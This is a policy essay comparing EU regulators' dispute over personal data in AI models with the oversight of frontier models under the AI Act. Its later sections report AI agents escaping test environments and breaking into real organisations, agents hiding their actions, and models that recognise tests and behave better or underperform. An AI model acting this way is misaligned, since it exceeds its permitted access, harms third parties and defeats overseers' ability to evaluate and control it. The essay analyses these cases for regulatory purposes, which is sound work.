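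Asking what result would have changed each position can separate a dispute about facts from a dispute about law. Suppose that in the summer of 2024 researchers had asked a popular model for the birthdays of 10,000 private individuals and received 9,000 correct answers. Under the Board's later test, that model could not have been anonymous. If years of skilled attacks had extracted no personal data, a developer would have had a good argument that it was anonymous.

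Neither result would have refuted Hamburg's main argument. If tokens and the relations between them never relate to a person, the number of birthdays a model outputs is irrelevant. The Danish position was almost as hard to refute with evidence from attacks, because it treated a successful attack as a possible breach that didn't change the model's status.

The disagreement was therefore mainly about the legal test, and the choice of test determined which facts mattered. Hamburg's fallback arguments, that correct outputs might be coincidence and that attacks take disproportionate effort, did depend on facts, and experiments weakened them. The experiments also made Hamburg's main argument harder to defend in public, because few people will accept that a model that outputs someone's address holds nothing about them.

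### Few specialists, and mostly lawyers

Most authorities could not have run such experiments themselves. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights conducted 70 interviews with heads and staff of authorities in all 27 member states. Several interviewees said they struggled to recruit people with the right legal and technical skills because they had to compete with private companies. In some countries, civil service competitions attracted generalists, whom the authority then had to train on the job. Interviewees also had difficulty assessing electronic evidence, and some authorities lacked the resources to start their own investigations.

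This shortage already existed in 2020, when the browser company Brave counted specialist technology investigators and found that only six national authorities had more than ten, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Seven countries had one or two. When the EDPB (2023) asked authorities about their resources, 57% said they were not properly equipped to contribute to cooperation and consistency, the joint work that includes the Board's opinions. Between 2020 and 2024, the authorities' budgets grew by 64% in Ireland and 26% in Denmark but shrank by 15% in Greece. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) also identified gaps in technical expertise.

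These figures make comparisons between countries look more reliable than they are. Ireland reported the equivalent of 200 full-time staff working on cooperation and consistency, and Denmark reported 1.2. But the Irish authority had only 213 staff in early 2024, according to Euronews, so it must have counted nearly all of them.

An authority's resources also predict its position poorly. The Irish authority was among the best staffed, yet its request cites almost no research. Hamburg, a state authority without its own seat on the Board, cited nine papers. A lack of specialists may explain why authorities relied on general descriptions and tested no models, but it does not explain why they disagreed about whether models hold personal data.

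The Board gets technical help in two ways. Its Technology Expert Subgroup prepares texts on subjects such as encryption and new technologies. The subgroup's members are staff from the authorities, so it depends on the same few specialists whom the authorities find hard to recruit. The Support Pool of Experts is a list of outside specialists whom the Board can hire for particular projects. Their fields include AI, anonymisation, cryptology and data science (EDPB, 2026). The Board's staff screen the applications before evaluators make the final assessment.

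Reports from the pool contain the contractors' views and do not commit the Board. In October 2026, for example, the Board published a pool report on smart glasses alongside its own statement, according to a notice reposted by Europrivacy. None of the 19 references in the opinion on AI models is a report from the pool.

The EDPB says that lawyers in its Secretariat draft most of its Article 64 opinions, while the Secretariat's IT staff mainly run the Board's internal systems. The Secretariat has no budget of its own and is funded from the European Data Protection Supervisor's, which was €24.3 million in 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The Commission had rejected a requested increase for 2023 (EFDPO's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals’ data protection rights at risk*). The Secretariat's workload in 2024 was expected to be higher than ever before, according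 to an official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In fourteen weeks, a small legal office could read research papers but could not test a language model.

### What can be traced to the consultation

The Irish Data Protection Commission's request had the clearest influence on the text. The EDPB adopted the request's definition of an AI model, answered its questions in order and quoted its passage on vulnerabilities. The 2018 article by Veale and colleagues, the only academic work in the request, became the first item on the EDPB's list of extraction research.

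The influence of the stakeholder event is harder to establish. Participants disagreed about whether an authority should consider hacking or only normal use of a model, and the Board included both. One participant wanted authorities to judge how developers build their models, and the Board put design first on its list of evidence. NGOs warned of an arms race between attackers and defenders, and the Board wrote that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covers.

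These similarities prove little, because each point also follows from older law. The GDPR already required authorities to consider outsiders and advances in technology, and the Working Party had advised controllers in 2014 to keep reassessing the risk. A distinctive proposal made at the event that later appeared in the opinion would be better evidence, but the public accounts of the event contain no clear example.

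The requests that failed are easier to identify. Industry associations had suggested guidelines instead of a fast opinion, and some NGOs wanted developers to stop using personal data. The Board accepted neither request. But participants may have persuaded members to drop or soften a passage that nobody outside the Board saw. A published account of which objections led to which changes, like the one members heard for the ePrivacy guidelines, would have answered most of these questions.

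The consultation may have had more effect on how the Board works. In July 2024 the European Commission called for meaningful consultation before the Board adopts opinions. In October the members still insisted that the event on AI models would set no precedent. But in December 2025 the Board held another event, on anonymisation and pseudonymisation (EDPB, 2026), seven months before it published its draft guidelines on anonymisation.

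### What the members agreed on

The GDPR obliges every authority to contribute to its consistent application, and the Irish authority had asked for a common position. The Board needed only a simple majority to adopt one, so it could have set a specific rule, such as a numerical threshold or a presumption against anonymity for all large language models, against the wishes of many members. Instead, it chose a text that nearly all members could support.

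One likely reason is that the Board depends on its members to apply what it adopts. If an authority ignores an opinion, the others can seek a binding decision, but the Board says it had never adopted one on that ground by the end of 2023. Authorities also prefer informal methods when they deal with one another directly. By then they had sent 12,313 voluntary requests for assistance and only 971 formal ones, which carry a legal deadline.

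Case-by-case assessment suits a board of national authorities, because no member has to give up its powers or reopen an old decision. The EDPB also allowed approaches not on its list of evidence, if they protect people equally well. Denmark could keep treating simple statistical models as anonymous, and authorities that distrusted language models could demand extensive proof of anonymity.

Still, the members agreed on substance as well as procedure. They rejected a general exemption for AI models, required the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every person, and expected the developer to prove that it was. Hamburg's main thesis is incompatible with rejecting a general exemption.

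The regulators did not agree on how to decide a difficult case, such as a model on the developer's own servers that gives out telephone numbers only when the output filter is off. Two authorities could follow the same procedure and cite the same opinion, yet disagree about whether that model is anonymous.

### Workload, location and competitiveness

Authorities also have their own interests. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 11,091 new cases in 2024, Euronews reported, and it gave the efficient handling of complaints about AI as a reason for requesting a common position. This explains why and when Ireland asked, but not the answer it received. If saving work had been the main aim, Hamburg's position would have been attractive, because it would have removed every complaint about what a language model contains.

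The location of companies explains even less. If authorities went easy on the companies they host, Ireland would probably have sided with Denmark and Hamburg, but it had taken X to court and persuaded Meta to pause its AI training. Hamburg, where Google and Meta have German offices, supported Ireland against Meta.

The interests of organisations that use AI fit the two permissive positions better. The Danish authority was advising public bodies that wanted to start AI projects. The HmbBfDI wrote its paper to help companies and public authorities, and Hamburg's own government was running a chatbot. A model that holds no personal data is much simpler for such organisations to use. But Baden-Württemberg's authority advised the same kinds of organisation and reached a different view, so their interests cannot have been decisive either.

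The language of the opinion reflects worries about competitiveness. The EDPB described the GDPR as a framework that "encourages responsible innovation", and on the last day the members added an opening statement on the benefits of AI. The test of anonymity remained strict, but developers got confirmation that legitimate interests can justify training. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone traded one for the other, though such a bargain is plausible because the Board answered both questions together.

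Political pressure became more explicit later. In the Board's annual report for 2025, its Chair promised to make compliance easier without letting simplification become deregulation (EDPB 2026). This later pressure cannot explain a text from 2024, though it may have affected the guidelines that followed.

### Three theories of expertise and regulation

Political scientists and science policy scholars have developed general accounts of how officials deal with technical uncertainty. Three of these accounts lead to different expectations about this case.

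The political scientist Peter Haas gave experts the largest role. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he described networks of specialists who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of proof and a policy aim. He argued that governments turn to these networks when they are uncertain, and that countries whose officials listen to the same experts will come to adopt similar policies. Hamburg and the Board read the same two papers, so his argument implies that they should have converged, but they did not. The researchers who extract training data share methods but had no common view on what the law should count as personal data.

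Data protection officials look more like the network Haas described. They share a legal tradition and a commitment to privacy, and are in constant contact. They have also been influential before. In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008), the political scientist Abraham Newman traced how national authorities pushed for the 1995 Data Protection Directive, using their expertise and their power to block data transfers. But these officials split over whether AI models hold personal data.

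Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and the state, examined scientific advice to American regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She used the term "regulatory science" for research and reviews that serve official decisions, often under time pressure and without settled standards. She found that advisers and officials keep negotiating which questions are scientific and which are political, and that the most successful arrangements leave room for this negotiation. Her work suggests that the authorities would present legal choices as technical findings and agree on wording that can be read either way.

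Under the heading of "technical evaluation", the HmbBfDI stated that training removes references to individuals, although what counts as a reference is a legal question. The Board's word "insignificant" sounds like a measurement, but the Board gave no number, so an authority can also treat it as a legal judgement. Jasanoff's account therefore fits the case best, but it is also the hardest of the three to refute, because almost any regulatory dispute involves some argument about where science ends. The Danish memo is a partial exception because it accepted an opponent's technical description and disagreed openly about the law.

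In *Learning from Difference* (2008), Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin argued that many EU bodies work by a cycle they called experimentalist governance. Central and national bodies agree on broad goals, national bodies pursue them in their own way, all of them report and compare the results, and together they revise the goals and methods. In the dispute over whether models hold personal data, the theory predicts an open-ended opinion, different national approaches and a revision based on what worked.

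The authorities have completed about half of this cycle. They have a common framework and have tried different methods, including Danish legal analysis, the French testing library and Irish advice before launch. But without published decisions on named language models, they have few results to compare. The Board revised its approach to inference in 2026, but the draft does not cite experience with cases under the opinion as the reason, and the new emphasis on who holds the data came from the SRB judgment. The French library could provide comparable results if several authorities used it and shared their findings.

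### Weighing the causes

The different legal tests account for most of the original disagreement. Some of the rest arose because the authorities had different models in mind. Denmark wrote for municipalities with many kinds of AI, while Hamburg wrote only about large language models. The Irish caseload and the threat of objections from other authorities best explain why the Board took up the question when it did.

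Much of the common position comes from older law and the wording of the Irish question, which the Board could have answered without any research on language models. Expertise from the extraction experiments allowed the Board to broaden its answer to include models that retain personal data by accident, but did not supply a threshold. The effect of the consultation remains unknown.

This ranking is tentative because it rests on one case and the Board deliberated in private. The published text doesn't show whether the research persuaded the drafters or whether they settled on a position first and looked for citations afterwards.

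Eight months before its opinion on AI models, the Board used the same procedure to adopt an opinion on "consent or pay", an issue that also sharply divided those affected. It concluded that large platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer users only those two options. The procedure therefore does not prevent the Board from stating the usual result. For AI models, the Board said only that most will need a thorough evaluation. This difference is some evidence that doubt about the technology, or disagreement over it, made the members more cautious.

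## Disputed properties of frontier AI models

Regulators face similar doubts about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They have to decide which models need special rules, what harm a model could help someone do, and whether it reliably does what its developer intended. In the EU, the main body responsible for these decisions is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

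### Does training compute mark a dangerous model?

The AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, each an addition or multiplication. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold.

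This measure is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation training will use before it begins, when there is no model to test. But the measure doesn't describe what the model can do.

The presumption can therefore cover models that pose no systemic risk and miss models that do, and the Act provides for both errors. A developer whose model exceeds the limit must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the limit itself through a delegated act, a detailed rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member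 states object.

The Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to change the limit. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ about two years after that. The Act partly allows for this by defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so an older capability can stop counting as high-impact when better models appear. That makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has yet prepared for, but less so for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because a better model doesn't make it any safer.

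In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer gave critics of compute limits new evidence (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. A regulator that relied on those estimates would therefore have misjudged these models.

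The disclosure matters more for rules that start at 10²⁶ than for the EU limit, which is ten times lower, because it does not show that any Claude model falls below the EU limit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model above 10²⁶, so most of the year's Claude models would not need one. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may have exceeded 10²⁶, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

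Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could gain a dangerous skill without any change in its loss. A regulator would also need the company's cooperation to measure loss.

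### Does a model have a dangerous capability?

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models above the compute limit, including by trying to make them misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet this duty. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it complies in another adequate way.

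Under the Code, a developer first defines risk tiers, which describe the capabilities that would make a model more dangerous. It then tests the model for each type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Testers should try to bring out the model's full capabilities, for example by giving it suitable tools. The developer compares the results with its tiers, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasons before release. The developer therefore makes the first assessment of the risk, using criteria that it largely sets itself.

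The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with its own evaluations, including "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter article, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps in at least one of ten attempts. Such a result is good evidence that a model has a capability, but failing all ten attempts would be weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries on average would still fail ten in a row about 35% of the time.

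Networks of this kind contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused credentials. A model that gets through one can attack a poorly maintained network by itself, but may not be able to break into a bank whose staff are watching for intruders. The added danger also depends on how many networks are poorly maintained and who can use the model.

Anthropic's data on automated AI research led to a dispute over this same step from evidence to danger. The company has an early-warning threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the company's case in detail. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.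 A companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. As with Hamburg and the Board, the two sides had seen much of the same evidence. Here, however, Anthropic had also set the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company had updated it since the previous report.

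The AI Office can test models without relying on the developer's results. It can request access to models, including their source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate them. Its main limit is staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for two years. Their remit includes classifying models and developing evaluation methods, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). As an advisory body, the panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, but the Office has to organise any test. At its November meeting, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European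 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The British institute has more practical experience but began with voluntary access, as did its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American body signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. Evaluators can get into a company sooner through voluntary access than through a legal dispute, but the company can refuse access to the model that most needs testing.

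### Is a model misaligned?

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer or users did not intend. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, discusses two interpretations of an incident involving OpenAI. Its default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Both can be true, but they call for different remedies. A better barrier around the test would be enough if the only problem was a gap in the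 old one, but not if more capable agents learn to look for gaps.

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One could call a model that breaks into a real company misaligned, or just mistaken about where it was. More logs might help settle this, for instance by showing that the model noticed real addresses and carried on, but someone would still have to decide how much a model should check before it acts.

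The absence of such incidents would not prove that a model is aligned either. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who run 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and need about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times daily. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises tests and behaves better in them, running more of the same tests won't help.

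Developers therefore have to argue from several kinds of evidence. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about does little expected harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and an alignment assessment. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow.

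METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as their best guess, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

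If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do enough damage, the argument for safety weakens with each more capable model, even if alignment is no worse. A regulator that recorded only the shared verdict of "low risk", and not the reasons for it, would miss this. METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

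In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can properly audit such claims yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing benchmarks. In Cotra's view, companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. METR's review suggests that an outsider can still help by separating the parts of an argument that support its conclusion from those that don't.

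### The AI Office begins to enforce the Act

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

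The Office has set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could be very useful on questions such as misalignment, because an employee may know of a failed test that no outsider would think to ask about.

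On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

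The AI Office has already gone further than the Danish agencies that questioned Microsoft about Copilot, which could not insist on test results. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about their agents' break-ins, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission, the Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

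These inquiries may have to settle whether the Act applies before they examine any developer's safety practices. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted in the coverage think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that an accidental escape is not a real-world test, since the Act uses that term for planned trials. The AI Office could answer that the same developers must also assess the risks of models they already sell, and that a failed containment is evidence about those risks. That argument would be stronger if the escaped model were already on the market.

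Everyone agreed that data protection authorities could investigate training on personal data, but their power over the finished model was disputed.

As of early December, the Office appears not to have fined any developer or published a finding that a particular frontier model is dangerous or misaligned. Four months is a short time for that, but some groups want the Office to move quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter on enforcement, said the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Office also faces pressure from the United States, whose president threatened the EU for fining Google under another law.

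### How the personal-data case compares

| | Personal data in models | Frontier models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that its model is anonymous | The developer must rebut the compute presumption and justify its risk assessment |
| Documentation | The Board lists evidence for authorities to request | Developers that follow the Code send a report before release |
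| Attack testing | Tests try to extract training data | Tests try to bring out dangerous skills or behaviour |
| Route to a common reading | The Board's opinions and binding decisions | The Commission decides for the EU, with advice from the AI Board and the panel |
| Independent access | Researchers can often use public parameters or an ordinary account | Evaluators often need unreleased models and internal records |

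The burden of proof looks similar for alignment, but failing to meet it has different consequences. If a developer cannot prove that its model is anonymous, the GDPR applies, with its familiar duties. If it cannot show that a powerful model poses no systemic risk, the AI Act's extra duties apply. No similar set of duties applies when a developer cannot prove that its model is aligned, so the AI Office would have to choose a response, from more monitoring to withdrawal, and justify it as proportionate. Because nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned, a strict reading of the burden could keep every frontier model off the market, while a lenient one could require only a long report.

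Documentation has the same weakness in both fields, since a developer describes its own precautions and chooses which tests to run. The AI Office has one advantage because the Code requires the report before release, while data protection authorities have mostly asked about models already in use. But the Code lets developers set their own risk tiers, so two reports may not be comparable, whereas the Board's test is the same for every developer.

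In tests for both extractable personal data and misalignment, one successful attack proves more than many failed ones. But a capable model that recognises a misalignment test may perform worse than it can or behave better than it usually does, whereas an address stored in its parameters stays the same when researchers look for it. Testing for misalignment therefore needs methods that extraction researchers could do without, such as examining the model's internal calculations or comparing test results with records of real use.

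The AI Act makes a common interpretation easier to reach than the GDPR does. Its Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so Denmark and Hamburg could not reach different official answers about the same model. Member states advise the Commission through the AI Board, which discussed capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). But no independent national authority can test the Commission's view by publishing a different one, as Hamburg's critics did. Disagreement is now more likely between the EU, Britain and the United States, and no institution has the power to settle it for all three. The UN's scientific panel can assess evidence but does not decide what is lawful.

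The disputes over personal data and misalignment differ most in whether outsiders can examine the evidence independently. Researchers found memorised telephone numbers in GPT-2 and ChatGPT without asking OpenAI's permission. Much of the best evidence on misalignment is in developers' internal records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins, then searched about 481 million. No outsider could have repeated that search without the company's help.

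METR's work shows that evaluators' access to evidence can improve, but that it has limits. For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had answers to more than two dozen questions, but noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. By November, METR had extensive access to internal data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. This would help the evaluators form a better judgement, but readers would still have to trust a conclusion whose main evidence they cannot see, unless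 a regulator with its own right of access checks it.

The authorities in the personal-data dispute had a legal definition of personal data to argue about, and court rulings on how to apply it. The AI Act defines systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, but not a misaligned model. The Code describes loss of control as humans becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the UN panel uses a similar definition. Both definitions describe an outcome, but a regulator has to act before it happens, on signs such as deception in a test, and nobody has settled how many signs are enough to justify acting.

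Frontier models also change quickly. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, but METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the section on AI research on 5 November. A judgement based mainly on models' limited capabilities may be out of date by the time such reviews appear. The Board's opinion stayed current for longer because it described a test and left the facts about each model to later cases.

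Finally, the worst outcomes may be harder to correct than a leak of personal data. A leak of Anna Berg's address can do lasting harm, but an authority can still order changes, impose a fine and learn from the case before it deals with the next. If someone uses a model to cause a mass-casualty attack, or people permanently lose control of a system, there may be no comparable chance to correct the mistake. The likelihood of such outcomes is disputed. In its brief, the UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

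### Agree early or let regulators differ?

The best argument for an early common position is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. If regulators wait until they agree on what misalignment is, they might agree only after the disaster they wanted to prevent. Companies can also move tests or releases to places with weaker rules, while the effects of a stolen model or an escaped agent cross borders. Early rules can also help regulators get information. Without the power to ask again, the AI Office could not find out what OpenAI and Anthropic withheld from their voluntary submissions. With it, the Office will find out if the companies answer fully. The Board's opinion shows that regulators can agree on who must provide evidence before they agree on what it proves.

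The best argument for letting regulators differ is that a shared mistake is harder to notice than one regulator's mistake. If every authority uses the same benchmark, developers have reason to train for it, and nobody has an independent result for comparison. A common compute limit would have similar problems if algorithms improved faster than expected. If regulators used different measures, a British test might reveal a capability that a European one missed. In the personal-data dispute, Hamburg's bold position drew detailed replies, including Rosenthal's test of varied prompts. A cautious joint statement in 2024 might never have provoked those replies.

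Regulators can learn from their differences only if they publish results that others can compare. Data protection authorities have rarely done this for particular models, and confidentiality makes it even harder for frontier models. If the AI Office, the British institute and METR reach different conclusions from evidence they cannot show one another, outsiders can learn little about which method works.

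The two arguments also apply to different decisions. The risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to agree early on incident reports, access for evaluators and who can stop a dangerous test. It is a weaker reason to fix one benchmark or one threshold for computing operations, because a wrong measure can create false confidence when caution matters most. The two kinds of decision overlap, since a rule for stopping a test needs some measure of danger. A provisional trigger with a review date would limit the risk of relying on a wrong measure, if the regulator has the staff and evidence to review it.
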